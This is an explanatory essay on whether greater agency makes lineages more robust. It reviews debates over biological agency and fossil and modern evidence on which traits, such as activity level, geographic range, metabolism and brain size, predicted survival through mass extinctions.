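# Does greater agency make evolving systems more robust or more fragile?

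## What do agency, robustness and survival mean when applied to evolving systems?

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by sensing conditions, choosing among responses and changing one's situation. It comes in degrees. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a little, a crow that works out how to open a bin has more, and a person with a map and a boat has a great deal. Evolving systems are populations whose members reproduce with heritable differences, so that the make-up of the population changes over generations. People often assume that creatures that sense, decide and act more capably should be better at staying alive, and that their kind should last longer. The same assumption influences what people expect of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on their surroundings.

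Natural selection produced most of the capability that living things have. Individuals differ, some of the differences pass from parent to offspring, and some of those affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common. Biologists call this reproductive success fitness, and they measure it relative to the rest of the population under the conditions of the time. Selection does not favor a variant because it will be useful later.

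### The claim in its strongest form

The science writer Philip Ball comes close to stating the assumption outright in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023), a review of research on the subject. He argues that a fixed list of instructions fails when something unexpected happens, and that living things keep meeting challenges that evolution is too slow to deal with. Selection should therefore produce organisms that can improvise. An organism that adapts its behaviour to a range of changes "seems sure to be more fit" than one that relies on luck.

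Ball lists three ways an organism might respond to a change such as a rise in temperature or salinity. It can keep its internal conditions stable, restore the old conditions around it, or leave. More agency should help with all three. Sharper senses give earlier warning, better prediction gives more time to prepare, and a longer range puts more refuges within reach. An animal that digs, builds or stores food can also make a refuge where none exists.

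The strongest form of the argument that agency increases robustness is an argument from dominance. If one animal can do everything another can do and more, it can respond to any threat as the other would, and sometimes it will have a better response. It should therefore survive everything the other survives, and more.

The logic holds only if maintaining the extra capacities takes no resources and the animal chooses well among its options. Ball's remark is also about fitness, which compares individuals in one population. We would need separate evidence to show whether a species full of fit individuals is less likely to die out.

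### What counts as agency

Philosophers have worked on goal-directedness longer than on any other part of agency. Ball describes a proposal by Ernest Nagel, which Lee and McShea later developed, that splits it into two tendencies. Persistence is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. Plasticity, as used here, is the tendency to reach the same goal from many starting points. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle moving away from a dung pile, whose behaviour is plastic because it moves away wherever it starts. Researchers can measure both tendencies in simple cases, such as bacteria swimming towards food. But a marble in a bowl also shows both tendencies, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push and can do so from any side, and it isn't considered an agent.

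The marble has no choice of responses and no control over the bowl. Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, builds both into a theory with three ingredients: the organism's goals, its repertoire of available actions, and "affordances", the opportunities and obstacles that its surroundings present, such as an open or a shut door. *Naturalizing relevance realization* sets out the theory at length. *Forces, friction and fractionation* (Buskell and Currie, 2017), a review of Walsh's 2015 book, illustrates the idea with moose. A moose's sensitive, grasping lips let it strip fresh leaves from branches in a forest, but they are much less useful without the forest. An animal can therefore lose control over its situation even though the animal itself hasn't changed, which makes it hard to treat capability as a fixed possession.

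There is no accepted scale of agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper that covers biological, social and artificial systems, recommends treating agency as several dimensions, each of which can be more or less developed. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell similarly warns against criteria that sort everything into agents and non-agents. His colleague Henry Potter wants empirical indicators for the separate dimensions. Samir Okasha, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, is more skeptical. He distinguishes organisms that really are agents from those that only behave as if they were, and suspects that "agency" is very often a grand name for plasticity, the ability to respond differently to different conditions.

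### Has evolution increased it?

Rosslenbroich (2009), in *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution*, offers a reason to think that capacities of this sort have grown. The hypothesis is that major innovations in animal evolution share a feature: they made the individual organism less subject to the direct influence of its environment. Rosslenbroich calls this autonomy and finds five elements in it, which turn up in different combinations:

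- separation from the environment, by membranes, skins, shells or feathers;
- homeostasis, the regulation that keeps internal conditions steady;
- larger bodies, which have less surface for their mass, so that outside fluctuations reach the interior slowly and regulation has time to work;
- internalization, the movement of structures and functions from the outside of the body to the inside;
- flexibility, both physiological and behavioural, including the capacity to move.

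The transition from bacteria to more complex cells shows several of these at once. Many bacteria release digestive enzymes into their surroundings and absorb the products. Complex cells digest food internally, and by one account that Rosslenbroich quotes, this freed them from living within their food supply and let them hunt. Multicellular animals went further by surrounding their cells with a shared internal fluid that the body regulates.

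In Rosslenbroich's theory, autonomy is always relative, since every organism still depends on exchange with its environment. Many lineages (lines of descent) became more autonomous independently, rather than as part of a continuous trend. The theory describes this pattern but does not specify its causes.

Autonomy is also broader than agency. A clam's shell gives it a good deal of independence from the surrounding water, but the clam has very little choice about anything. The pattern is weak evidence about survival because it comes from transitions that succeeded and leaves out lineages that became more autonomous and then vanished. Rosslenbroich also leaves open whether some events in evolution destroy autonomy. Tapeworms, which have lost their guts and rely on their hosts' digestion, suggest that losing autonomy can be an advantage. Bacteria are near the bottom of the autonomy scale, yet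 they have lasted more than three billion years.

### Does the concept do any work?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) conclude in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology* 38(2)) that the idea of agency has no research programme behind it. They criticise the view that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this view can advance experimental research, and hold that feedback mechanisms which evolved through natural selection explain the same phenomena better. DiFrisco added in Quanta Magazine that a behaviour's goal is simply the aspect of fitness it serves. He considers the claim that organisms devise their own goals untestable unless the organism can report on its mental states. Explaining an animal's behaviour by saying it acted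 "because of its agency" is circular.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, answers that this is a category error, because agency is a phenomenon to be explained, and mechanisms and selection are what explain it. Photosynthesis likewise names the result of many molecular events, and no one proposes to drop the word. Ball adds that adaptation alone predicts rather little. It predicts that foxes chase hares and hares run away, but which way a hare turns, or whether a tired fox gives chase, depends on how each animal weighs its circumstances at that moment.

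Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than mechanistic ones and can suggest hypotheses, but that they can also leave out critical details and mislead.

Ball's reply defends the modest version of agency but not the version that DiFrisco and Gawne attack. The modest version is enough for a question about survival. A palaeontologist can compare the losses of swimming and stationary animals without deciding whether those animals really want anything. Even if agency is only a grand name for plasticity, researchers can still measure plasticity.

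The charge of circularity does apply here, though. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh, whose 2022 paper is among the critique's targets, define biological agency partly as a system's capacity to participate in its own persistence. That may be a reasonable account of what living things do, but it would be useless as a measure here, because anyone who identified capable agents by their persistence would necessarily find that they persist. Any fair test has to measure agency by something other than survival.

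### Robust to what, for how long, and at which level?

Robustness is the ability to keep working through a stated kind of disturbance. Fragility is a large loss of function or survival from a stated kind of disturbance. The word "stated" matters in both. A shrew can forage through a cold night that leaves a lizard too stiff to move, but many lizards can go weeks without a meal and a shrew starves within a day or so. The shrew is robust to cold and fragile to hunger, and there is no sensible answer to which animal is more robust overall. (Resilience, in the ecologist C. S. Holling's sense, is something else again: the size of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different state, with speed of return as a separate measure.)

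The time period also matters. Bourrat and Barron point out that a cheetah's goal could equally be to catch prey or to produce offspring, depending on the time horizon. Fat reserves that carry an animal through a bad winter may be irrelevant to a drought lasting a thousand years. A shock is a disturbance that is sudden, severe or outside anything in the system's history of selection or training. A lineage's success against ordinary trouble is uncertain evidence of how it will fare in a shock.

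Whether a system survives an event can also depend on the level considered. A population is the members of one species living in one area, a species may consist of many populations, and a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. An ecosystem contains many clades together with their physical surroundings. Dinosaurs other than birds died out 66 million years ago, but the dinosaur clade survived because it includes birds.

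Agency varies across these levels. Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment to identify candidates for it, which asks whether a thing moved elsewhere in its normal environment could still maintain itself and reproduce. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many cells. Honey bee colonies also pass, since beekeepers routinely move them. Genes, tissues and organs mostly fail because they work only when something puts them back in a particular position in a larger system. The test does not cover species, but a species does not choose or act as a unit, and it goes extinct when its last member dies. Individuals and some colonies therefore make the choices, while the fossil record documents the extinction of species and larger groups.

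Large body size can help an individual survive without helping its species survive. A large animal has the slow-changing interior that Rosslenbroich describes and more room to store energy. Yet *Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) reports that the extinctions at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, fell more heavily on larger-bodied fish, lizards and snakes. Their size, though helpful in most years, did not protect those species then and may have made them more likely to die out.

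### How extinction keeps score

Most extinction is background extinction, the steady loss of species in ordinary times. Mass extinctions are brief peaks in which many unrelated groups disappear together. Payne and colleagues count five major ones in the history of animals, at about 443, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago, which puts them 51 to 135 million years apart. All five show evidence of rapid environmental change. Selection works generation by generation, so it has little opportunity to adapt any lineage to such rare events. A trait that helps a lineage survive a mass extinction probably evolved for some other reason.

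To find out whether a trait helped, palaeontologists measure extinction selectivity, the degree to which the trait changes the odds that a species or genus (a group of closely related species) dies out. A standard method is logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

Here p is the probability that a genus dies out during an interval, x is the trait, and b is the selectivity. If b is zero, the trait made no difference to extinction, and if it is negative, genera with more of the trait were less likely to die out.

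Extinction can become more severe while becoming less selective. Suppose that in an ordinary interval 20 of 100 mobile genera and 50 of 100 stationary ones die out. The odds of extinction are 20 to 80 for the mobile genera and 50 to 50 for the stationary ones, a fourfold difference. If a catastrophe instead kills 70 of the mobile genera and 75 of the stationary ones, far more genera die out. But the odds differ by a factor of only about 1.3, so mobility offers little protection.

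Geographic range shows a similar pattern. Payne and colleagues report that widespread genera are more likely than others to survive background intervals, the periods between mass extinctions. This is expected, since a regional disaster rarely reaches all of their populations. During mass extinctions the advantage shrinks greatly, though it does not always vanish, so someone who studied only background intervals would overestimate how much a wide range protects a genus.

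### Measuring agency in animals nobody can watch

Fossils do not preserve decisions, and no one can measure agency directly even in living species. Researchers instead use proxies, each of which captures only part of it.

| Stand-in | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility | The ability to leave a bad place or seek out a better one | How well the animal picks a direction, and whether anywhere better lies within reach |
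| Metabolic rate | The energy available for action; close to what the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij calls power, the energy an organism takes up and spends per unit of time | Choice. An animal can spend energy on growth or body heat without gaining any new response |
| Brain size, usually relative to body size | Some of the capacity to process information and learn | How the brain is wired, and every organism without a brain |
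| Recorded innovations, such as reports of birds trying new foods | Behavioural flexibility, the ability to change behaviour within a lifetime in response to new conditions | Extinct animals, and living ones that few people watch; whether the new behaviour spread or did any good |
| Breadth of niche | The range of foods, habitats or conditions a species can use: wide in a generalist, narrow in a specialist | The source of the breadth, which may be a tough physiology, or many individuals with narrow and differing habits |

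The stand-ins also correlate with other traits. A large, fast predator tends to need a lot of food, sit near the top of the food chain and have a small population, and any of these might have caused its extinction. Payne and colleagues make this point about body size, which correlates with so many features of an animal's physiology and ecology that a size bias alone cannot identify the cause of extinction. They recommend analysing several traits together. Even then, a difference in mobility between burrowing clams and swimming fish may affect their odds of extinction without showing much about the value of a large brain.

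## Did more active animals survive mass extinctions better?

The palaeontologist David Raup spent years asking whether species die out because of bad genes or bad luck. In *Extinction* (1981), he raised the possibility that most extinction is not selective. In a 1991 essay, also titled *Extinction*, he complained that people too readily assume it is. Dinosaurs and mammals coexisted for about 140 million years, and they differ in so many ways that almost any difference can be used afterwards to explain why one group died out and the other didn't. Raup found no hard evidence that the dinosaurs were inferior, other than their extinction.

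Anyone who claims that activity helped animals survive runs the same risk. A fair test has to measure activity independently of survival and allow for the possibility that a catastrophe changes which traits help.

### Do the rules change in a catastrophe?

Raup's book *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?* (1991) describes three modes of extinction:

- In a "field of bullets", species die at random and no trait makes a difference.
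- In "fair game", the species that are better adapted to ordinary life are the ones that survive.
- In "wanton extinction", some traits do protect their owners, but those traits evolved for other reasons and may have been useless in ordinary times.

The modes of extinction differ in selectivity, the slope b in the regression that palaeontologists use. In a field of bullets, b is zero for every trait. In fair game, b has the same sign in a catastrophe as in ordinary times. In wanton extinction, b is not zero, but its value can't be predicted from ordinary times.

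Random losses can look like selection. Suppose a catastrophe kills 90% of species at random. A genus with two species has an 81% chance of losing both, while a genus with twenty has only a 12% chance of losing them all. Someone comparing the surviving genera with the dead ones might credit the larger genus with a superior trait, even though its only advantage was having more species.

Raup also gave a reason to expect mass extinctions to follow unfamiliar rules. The average species in the fossil record lasts about four million years, so it has survived a huge number of fires, hard winters and epidemics. Whatever kills it is probably outside its normal experience. Much of its protection until then comes from a wide range, because a local disaster leaves survivors elsewhere. Raup's example of a species that lost this protection is the heath hen, a North American grouse. It once lived from Maine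 to Virginia, but by 1870 hunting had left survivors only on the island of Martha's Vineyard. A refuge helped the population grow from fifty birds in 1908 to about two thousand in 1915. The next year, the birds suffered a fire, a severe winter, an influx of goshawks and a disease from domestic turkeys. The population never recovered, and the last bird disappeared in 1932.

David Jablonski of the University of Chicago argued in *Science* in 1986 that many traits that protect animals from extinction in ordinary times don't help in mass extinctions. He compared how clams and snails of the late Cretaceous fared before and during the mass extinction that ended the period. Before it, species and genera lasted longer if their larvae fed while drifting in the plankton, if their species had wide ranges, or if the genus contained many species. None of these helped in the mass extinction, but a genus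 was still safer if it was widespread as a whole, even if each of its species had a small range. Jablonski described the history of life as alternating between ordinary and mass extinction regimes, and concluded that the mass extinction was neither a more intense version of ordinary extinction nor purely random. His view is close to Raup's idea of wanton extinction.

That comparison covered molluscs and focused on one catastrophe. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (Monarrez, Heim and Payne, 2023) tested the idea on more than 6,500 genera from five classes of bottom-dwelling marine animals, from 485 million to one million years ago. It used capture–mark–recapture models, which ecologists developed to estimate animal populations from repeated partial samples. The models estimate separately the chance that a genus survived and the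 chance that anyone would find its fossils if it had, because a genus with a poor fossil record can seem to have died out when its later fossils just haven't been found.

| Class | Wide range in background intervals | Wide range in mass extinctions | Body size in background intervals | Body size in mass extinctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bivalves (clams, oysters) | Strong protection | Weaker protection | Small genera at greater risk | No measurable effect |
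| Gastropods (snails) | Strong protection | Weaker protection | Small genera at greater risk | Small genera at greater risk |
| Rhynchonellate brachiopods | Strong protection | No significant effect | No significant effect | No measurable effect |
| Strophomenate brachiopods | Strong protection | No significant effect | No significant effect | No measurable effect |
| Trilobites | Strong protection | No significant effect | No significant effect | Large genera at greater risk |

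(Brachiopods are two-shelled filter feeders that look like clams but are not closely related to them.)

The results support Jablonski's claim that the rules of survival change during mass extinctions, but more strongly for some classes than for others. For both classes of brachiopods, the best-fitting model used the same rules for background and mass extinction intervals. The data also include only five mass extinction intervals, against 81 background ones. The models average over those five events, so a trait that helped in one mass extinction and did harm in another could appear to have no effect.

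### A test of activity

Activity level is closer to agency than geographic range, which is a property of a species, or body size, which is a poor guide to what an animal can do. *Organism activity levels predict marine invertebrate survival during ancient global change extinctions* (Clapham, 2017) tested this trait in 3,986 genera of bottom-dwelling invertebrates, most of them with shells or other hard skeletons, using nearly 111,000 fossil occurrences from about 280 to 167 million years ago. That span includes four crises in which volcanic carbon dioxide probably warmed the oceans, made them more acidic and reduced their oxygen. Two were the mass extinctions at the ends of the Permian and Triassic periods. The other two, the Guadalupian extinction about 260 million years ago and the Toarcian extinction about 183 million years ago, were smaller.

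Clapham scored each group with an "activity quotient" that Peck and colleagues had devised in 2009 for living Antarctic animals. It combines four ratings: how the animal feeds, what type of movement it makes, how fast it moves and how often. The quotient is the fourth root of their product:

activity quotient = (feeding × movement type × speed × frequency)^(1/4)

An animal with ratings of 4, 2, 2 and 1 would have a quotient of 2, the fourth root of their product, 16. Doubling any one rating raises the quotient by only about 19%, so an animal needs fairly high ratings on all four to get a high quotient. None of the ratings measures how well an animal senses its surroundings or chooses among responses.

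For each geological stage, Clapham then used logistic regression to test whether the quotient predicted which genera survived. More active genera were significantly more likely to survive the Guadalupian, end-Permian and end-Triassic extinctions. This held whether survival was defined as reappearing at any later time or in the next stage. Activity did not predict survival in the Toarcian crisis. That extinction was small, and because it occurred early in a stage, the data mix animals from before and after it.

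Activity usually made no difference to survival in ordinary intervals, and in some it may have been a disadvantage. In a few ordinary stages, the effect was statistically significant under one definition of survival but not the other. Clapham treats these results cautiously because testing this many stages will probably produce a false positive or two.

Wanton extinction predicts that a trait can have little effect in ordinary times but help in a catastrophe. Geographic range shows the reverse pattern, protecting genera best in ordinary times.

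### How large is the advantage?

The odds of survival rose by about 10% for each unit of the activity quotient. One unit is roughly the difference between a typical brachiopod and a clam that lives buried in the sediment and filters its food.

A 10% rise in the odds of survival is only a small rise in the probability of survival. If 20% of the less active genera survive, their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. A 10% increase brings the odds to 0.275, which is a probability of 0.275 / 1.275, or about 21.6%. Out of a thousand genera, 216 would survive instead of 200. An advantage of two units would raise survival to about 23%. More active animals were therefore still far from safe, and Clapham notes that the end-Permian extinction devastated nearly every group, including the active ones.

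The estimate may understate the effect of whatever activity is a proxy for. Clapham had to assign quotients to whole orders and classes, so nearly all snails have the same one, whether they hunted or sat still. Errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker. Other traits and chance also affected which animals survived, and the crises combined several stresses that may have affected different animals differently.

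The changes on the sea floor were much larger than one would expect from the 10% figure. Before the end-Permian extinction, brachiopods outnumbered bivalves. According to Stanford's *Researchers confirm cause of Earth's biggest mass extinction* (2026), the event wiped out nearly all brachiopods but only about half of molluscs, the group that includes clams and snails. Today there are about 400 brachiopod species and 10,000 to 15,000 bivalve species. If, say, 5% of brachiopods and 50% of clams had survived, the clams' odds of survival would have been 19 times the brachiopods'. A one-unit difference in activity cannot explain a gap that large, so clams must have had some other advantage that the quotient measures only roughly.

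Clapham found that the average activity of sea-floor animals jumped after both the end-Permian and end-Triassic extinctions. Between extinctions, the average seems to have drifted back down as corals, brachiopods and other stationary groups recovered, although the statistical evidence for this drift is weak. Each jump was larger than the decline that followed, so sea-floor animals ended up more active on average than before.

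### Heat and oxygen at the end of the Permian

The leading explanation for the clams' other advantage is how they get oxygen. As water warms, a cold-blooded animal's metabolism speeds up and it needs more oxygen, but the water holds less. Active animals tend to have a larger aerobic scope, the difference between their maximum and resting metabolic rates, because they need it for bursts of movement. In a warming sea, they can use this spare capacity to stay alive.

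Active animals may also cope better with rising carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide diffuses from a marine animal's body fluids into the water only while its concentration is higher inside the animal. Active animals produce more of the gas and normally have higher levels of it in their fluids, so it keeps diffusing out even when the level in seawater rises. Exercise also makes body fluids more acidic, and animals that exercise often may be better at correcting this.

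The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, is the most severe test of these ideas. Stanford estimates that 96% of marine species were lost, while *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026), a review of past warming events, estimates 80 to 90%. Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018) simulated the climate of the time and found that warming and oxygen loss together could account for more than half of the losses. But their physiological data came from species that other scientists had already measured, which included many commercially important fish and crustaceans and very few relatives of the main victims.

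In *Differences in physiological tolerance to global warming caused the Permian-Triassic transition* (2026), Marquez, Penn and colleagues compared living members of the "Paleozoic fauna", the groups such as brachiopods and sea lilies that dominated before the extinction, with living members of the "Modern fauna", which includes clams and snails. The sample had 38 species, nine Paleozoic and 29 Modern, according to ScienceAlert's *Earth's biggest mass extinction reveals chilling parallels to today's world* (2026). The researchers tested some species themselves and took data on the rest from earlier studies.

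In the experiments, researchers put an animal in a chamber and monitored its oxygen use at different temperatures to find its critical oxygen level, below which it can no longer get enough oxygen to maintain its resting metabolism. *Comparing the hypoxia tolerance and temperature sensitivities of Paleozoic and modern marine fauna* (Marquez, Penn and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier stage of the project, with tests at five temperatures from 5 to 28°C. Independently of the experiments, the team also estimated species' hypoxia tolerance and temperature sensitivity from the temperatures and oxygen levels where they live.

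Animals from the Paleozoic fauna coped with less oxygen than modern ones, at least while resting, but their oxygen needs rose much faster with temperature. In simulations of the end-Permian climate, the Paleozoic fauna therefore lost more of its habitable sea floor, which matches its heavier losses in the fossil record. Stanford links the difference to body plans. Modern animals need more oxygen to begin with, but they have the muscles and gills to increase the supply. Brachiopods "have almost no meat," according to Erik Sperling, the study's senior author, while clams often have a bulky body and a muscular foot for digging.

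An animal that needs more oxygen in cool water could still survive warming better if its requirement rises less with temperature. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brachiopod needs at least 2 units of oxygen in cool water and a clam needs 3. Severe warming triples the brachiopod's requirement to 6 but raises the clam's by only half, to 4.5. If the warm sea holds 5 units, the clam lives and the brachiopod suffocates. If the sea instead stayed cool but its oxygen fell to 2.5 units, the brachiopod would live and the clam would die.

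This is good evidence for a physiological cause, because researchers measured the trait in experiments instead of inferring it from which animals survived. But nine species represent a fauna that once dominated the sea floor, and they descend from survivors, so they may be hardier than the lineages that died out. *The thermodynamic opportunities hypothesis* (2026), a study of flatfish metabolism, also criticises models that predict where marine animals can live from oxygen supply and demand, because they generally assume animals will not adjust their metabolism much to a new temperature. It adds that inferring tolerances from a species' range may confuse cause and effect, since species evolve to suit the places they live. These criticisms concern predictions for modern climate change. End-Permian warming of 8 to 12°C took thousands of years, which would have given populations more time to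 adjust.

### What a machine-learning model found in South China

In *Machine learning identifies ecological selectivity patterns across the end-Permian mass extinction*, Foster, Ayzel and colleagues (2022) studied the same event in South China, which has an unusually rich and continuous series of rocks from the period. They used a database of 25,683 fossil occurrences from 1,283 genera, including algae and single-celled organisms as well as animals. For each genus, they recorded ten ecological traits, its phylum and its number of species.

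They then trained a model made of decision trees, each of which sorts genera through a series of questions such as "does it have a shell?" and "can it move?". Each new tree corrects errors made by the earlier ones. Unlike a simple regression, this kind of model can account for traits that matter only in combination with others. The researchers tested it on genera left out of the training data, and for the extinction interval it scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

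The best predictors of extinction were the range of depths at which a genus lived, its number of species, the material of its skeleton and its physiology. The extinction rate of genera that lived only in deep basins rose from 38% before the event to 86% during it, probably because low-oxygen water spread through their habitat. Among genera restricted to shallower platforms, the rate barely changed, from 65% to 68%.

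Mobility also mattered, though less than these traits. Stationary genera were more likely than mobile ones to die out during the extinction interval, which lasted about 60,000 years, but not before it. This agrees with Clapham, although the two studies use overlapping fossil records and so are not fully independent. For genera that could move but did not always do so, this intermittent mobility contributed most to the model's prediction that they would survive.

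The importance of species number is harder to interpret. Genera with many species may tolerate a wider range of conditions. They would also be more likely to survive if species died out at random, as the lottery example shows, and they leave more fossils, so people are less likely to miss them.

Foster and colleagues conclude that a combination of heat, low oxygen and possibly acidification explains the pattern. Marquez and colleagues give more weight to the interaction of heat and oxygen. But *Thermal and nutrient stress drove Permian–Triassic shallow marine extinctions* (2024) finds that temperature and plankton productivity best explain the changes at Meishan, the most intensively studied site in South China. Food shortage would probably hurt animals with high energy needs, so it may have reduced the advantage of active animals without eliminating it.

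### Better oxygen supply or better choices?

The evidence suggests that active animals survived mass extinctions more because of what their bodies could tolerate than because of what they did. The fossil results would show that agency helped only if the animals' behavior was at least part of the reason they survived.

Clapham treats the activity quotient as a proxy for respiratory physiology and doubts that moving faster or more often directly helped animals survive. The comparison between brachiopods and burrowing clams supports this reading. Clams had an advantage over brachiopods even though they could only dig deeper or shift position slightly, and neither group could travel to a cooler ocean.

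The timescale also makes escape by individuals unlikely. The warming took thousands of years and affected oceans around the world, so an animal would have experienced very little of the change in its lifetime. Species can still move towards cooler water over many generations, but most sea-floor invertebrates do this when drifting larvae settle and survive in new places, so good judgement in adults would contribute little. The simulations by Marquez and colleagues also reproduce the old fauna's heavier losses using oxygen and temperature, without modelling any decisions by the animals.

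Behaviour may still have helped, for example if an animal could climb out of a patch of stagnant water or close up and wait. To separate the effects of behaviour and physiology, researchers would need to compare animals that had similar gills and circulation but moved or reacted differently. Clapham's scores do not allow this comparison because they are the same for whole groups. Foster and colleagues also warn that the survival of mobile genera does not identify a cause, because the physiology that goes with movement would have helped against heat, low oxygen and acidity.

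Activity may still have helped indirectly. Gills, muscles and circulation that can deliver a lot of oxygen quickly take considerable energy to build and maintain, and a major reason to have them is to move, dig and hunt. On this account, animals evolved these traits for activity, and the traits later happened to protect them from suffocating. Lineages with more capacity for action did last somewhat longer in these crises, but the benefit came from these traits and would extend only to disasters in which they are useful.

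### Why the cause of death matters

Fishing differs from the disasters that caused past mass extinctions. *Ecological selectivity of the emerging mass extinction in the oceans* (Payne, Bush and colleagues, 2016) compared threats to living marine animals with past extinctions, using 2,497 genera of molluscs and vertebrates. The study took the threat to living species from International Union for Conservation of Nature assessments and analysed four traits together: body size, mobility, whether the animals ate other animals, and whether they lived in open water or on the sea floor.

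Body size had by far the strongest association with threat. The odds that a genus is threatened increase 13-fold for each tenfold increase in body length. If a genus of 10-centimetre animals had a 5% chance of being threatened, an otherwise similar genus of one-metre animals would have a chance of about 41%. A one-unit difference in activity changes the odds by only 10%.

Mobile genera are also more threatened than stationary ones, though this result depends on how the researchers treat unassessed species. A threatened genus may still survive, so these figures describe only the risk of extinction.

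In the fossil record, by contrast, none of the past mass extinctions in the study preferentially removed large animals, and at the end of the Cretaceous mobile genera did better than stationary ones. Payne, Bush and colleagues attribute the modern pattern mainly to fishing and hunting. People target large animals and can pursue them across whole oceans. Size and speed protect a fish from most natural predators but are little use against a trawler. Size also makes the fish more worth catching.

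Swimming did not reliably protect animals in the past either. The same analysis found that open-water animals suffered more than sea-floor animals in every previous mass extinction. Some open-water animals only drift, but many are strong swimmers. Clapham's study covered only life on the sea floor, so its result does not show that the most mobile animals in the ocean were the safest.

High energy use can also be a liability where there are no hunters. In *Metabolic rates, climate and macroevolution*, Strotz, Saupe and colleagues (2018) examined 299 species of bivalves and snails that lived in the western Atlantic over roughly the last five million years, 178 of which are now extinct. They used body size and water temperature to estimate each species' basal metabolic rate, the energy an animal needs to maintain itself. In both groups, the extinct species had higher rates than the survivors,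 and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

When Strotz and colleagues divided the species by geographic range, they found a significant difference in metabolic rate only among narrowly distributed ones. High energy needs may therefore matter most when a species has nowhere else to persist if local conditions worsen. They acknowledge that metabolic rate may also stand in for something else, such as lifespan or population size.

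A follow-up, *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits* (Rojas-Ariza, Strotz and Lieberman, 2026), gives more limited support. It examined 105 of the same species and fourteen traits. The odds of survival fell by about 11% for each additional milliwatt of basal metabolism. The highest rates in the sample are on the order of 10 milliwatts, and a difference of that size would cut the odds to roughly a third. But the pattern was consistent only in bivalves, and none of the models for snails alone passed the researchers' checks. *Body-size evolution in gastropods across the Plio-Pleistocene extinction in the western Atlantic* (2024) also reports a different pattern for snails in the region, although it measured size directly and covered a different set of species. The follow-up could examine mobility only in bivalves, where it showed an initial association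 with survival but did not appear in either of the best models.

These findings are compatible with the Permian results because they concern different traits. Clapham's activity score is meant to reflect spare capacity, the amount by which an animal can raise its metabolism above the resting rate. Strotz and colleagues estimated the resting rate, which determines how much energy an animal needs each day even when inactive. Active animals tend to have more spare capacity and a higher resting rate. Spare capacity can save them when demand for oxygen rises suddenly, but their higher energy needs are more likely to kill them during a long period of poor feeding. This last point is an inference, since Strotz and colleagues did not establish what killed each species.

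Opposite effects can also cancel out in the data. For example, a heatwave might kill 80% of the stationary genera it strikes and 60% of the mobile ones, while a food shortage might kill 40% of the stationary genera it strikes and 60% of the mobile ones. If each disaster strikes half of the genera of each kind, both kinds lose 60% overall. A palaeontologist who pooled the two disasters would find no difference in survival, even though mobility helped in the heatwave and hurt in the food shortage.

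Something like this could explain why activity seems to make no difference in ordinary intervals. Over several million years, genera die out from many causes, some of which may favor active animals and others stationary ones. These effects could offset each other, leaving a clear difference only when one cause dominates, as in some mass extinctions. Clapham's data cannot distinguish this from the simpler possibility that activity rarely matters in ordinary times, because fossils seldom record what killed a genus.

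The modern ocean may eventually provide a test. Payne, Bush and colleagues expect that if climate change overtakes fishing as the main threat, losses will become more like those in earlier mass extinctions. The strong bias against large animals should then weaken, even though the ocean would contain the same kinds of animals.

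## Do larger brains and inventive behaviour protect species from extinction?

The activity scores that predicted survival on the ancient sea floor did not measure how well an animal senses, learns or chooses. Brain size and inventiveness are closer measures of those abilities, and researchers have data on them for thousands of living species and some extinct ones.

The results conflict. Bird species that people have seen trying new foods are less likely than others to be at risk of extinction, and the large mammals that survived the last ice age had bigger brains for their size than those that died out. But among mammals alive today, species with relatively big brains tend to be at greater risk.

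### What a large brain offers and what it costs

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals survive changing conditions by adjusting their behaviour. Eric Abelson, a biologist who studies brain size and extinction, gives an example in Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. If a landscape turns colder, an animal that can't grow denser fur might build a warmer nest or spend more time in the sun.

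Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, tested the prediction that birds in more variable places have larger brains. They estimated brain size in 1,217 species by filling the skulls of museum specimens with lead shot and measuring its volume, then compared the results with 15 years of satellite data on plant growth and snow. Among species that stay in one region all year, those in more variable regions had larger brains for their body size. Long-distance migrants, which avoid the winter, had smaller ones.

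Across all the resident birds, environmental variation accounted for only about 4% of the variation in brain size, though the figure for owls was 44%. Grouse, pheasants and their relatives did not fit the pattern, perhaps because they survive the winter with a low metabolism and low-quality food that is always available, such as conifer needles, and so have less need to be clever. Because winter comes every year, a brain that helps birds survive it may not help them survive an unexpected shock.

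A competing explanation is that large brains make species more vulnerable to extinction because they use a lot of energy and slow reproduction. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains had 19% fewer offspring than those bred for small brains. Mammals with large brains also tend to have longer pregnancies and wean their young later.

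Slow reproduction limits how many deaths a population can replace. Suppose one species can grow by 25% a year and hunters kill 20% of it each year. Its numbers hold steady, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A larger-brained species can grow by only 5% a year, but it avoids hunters well enough that they kill only 10%. Its numbers still fall by 5.5% a year and halve in about twelve years, even though each animal is less likely to be killed.

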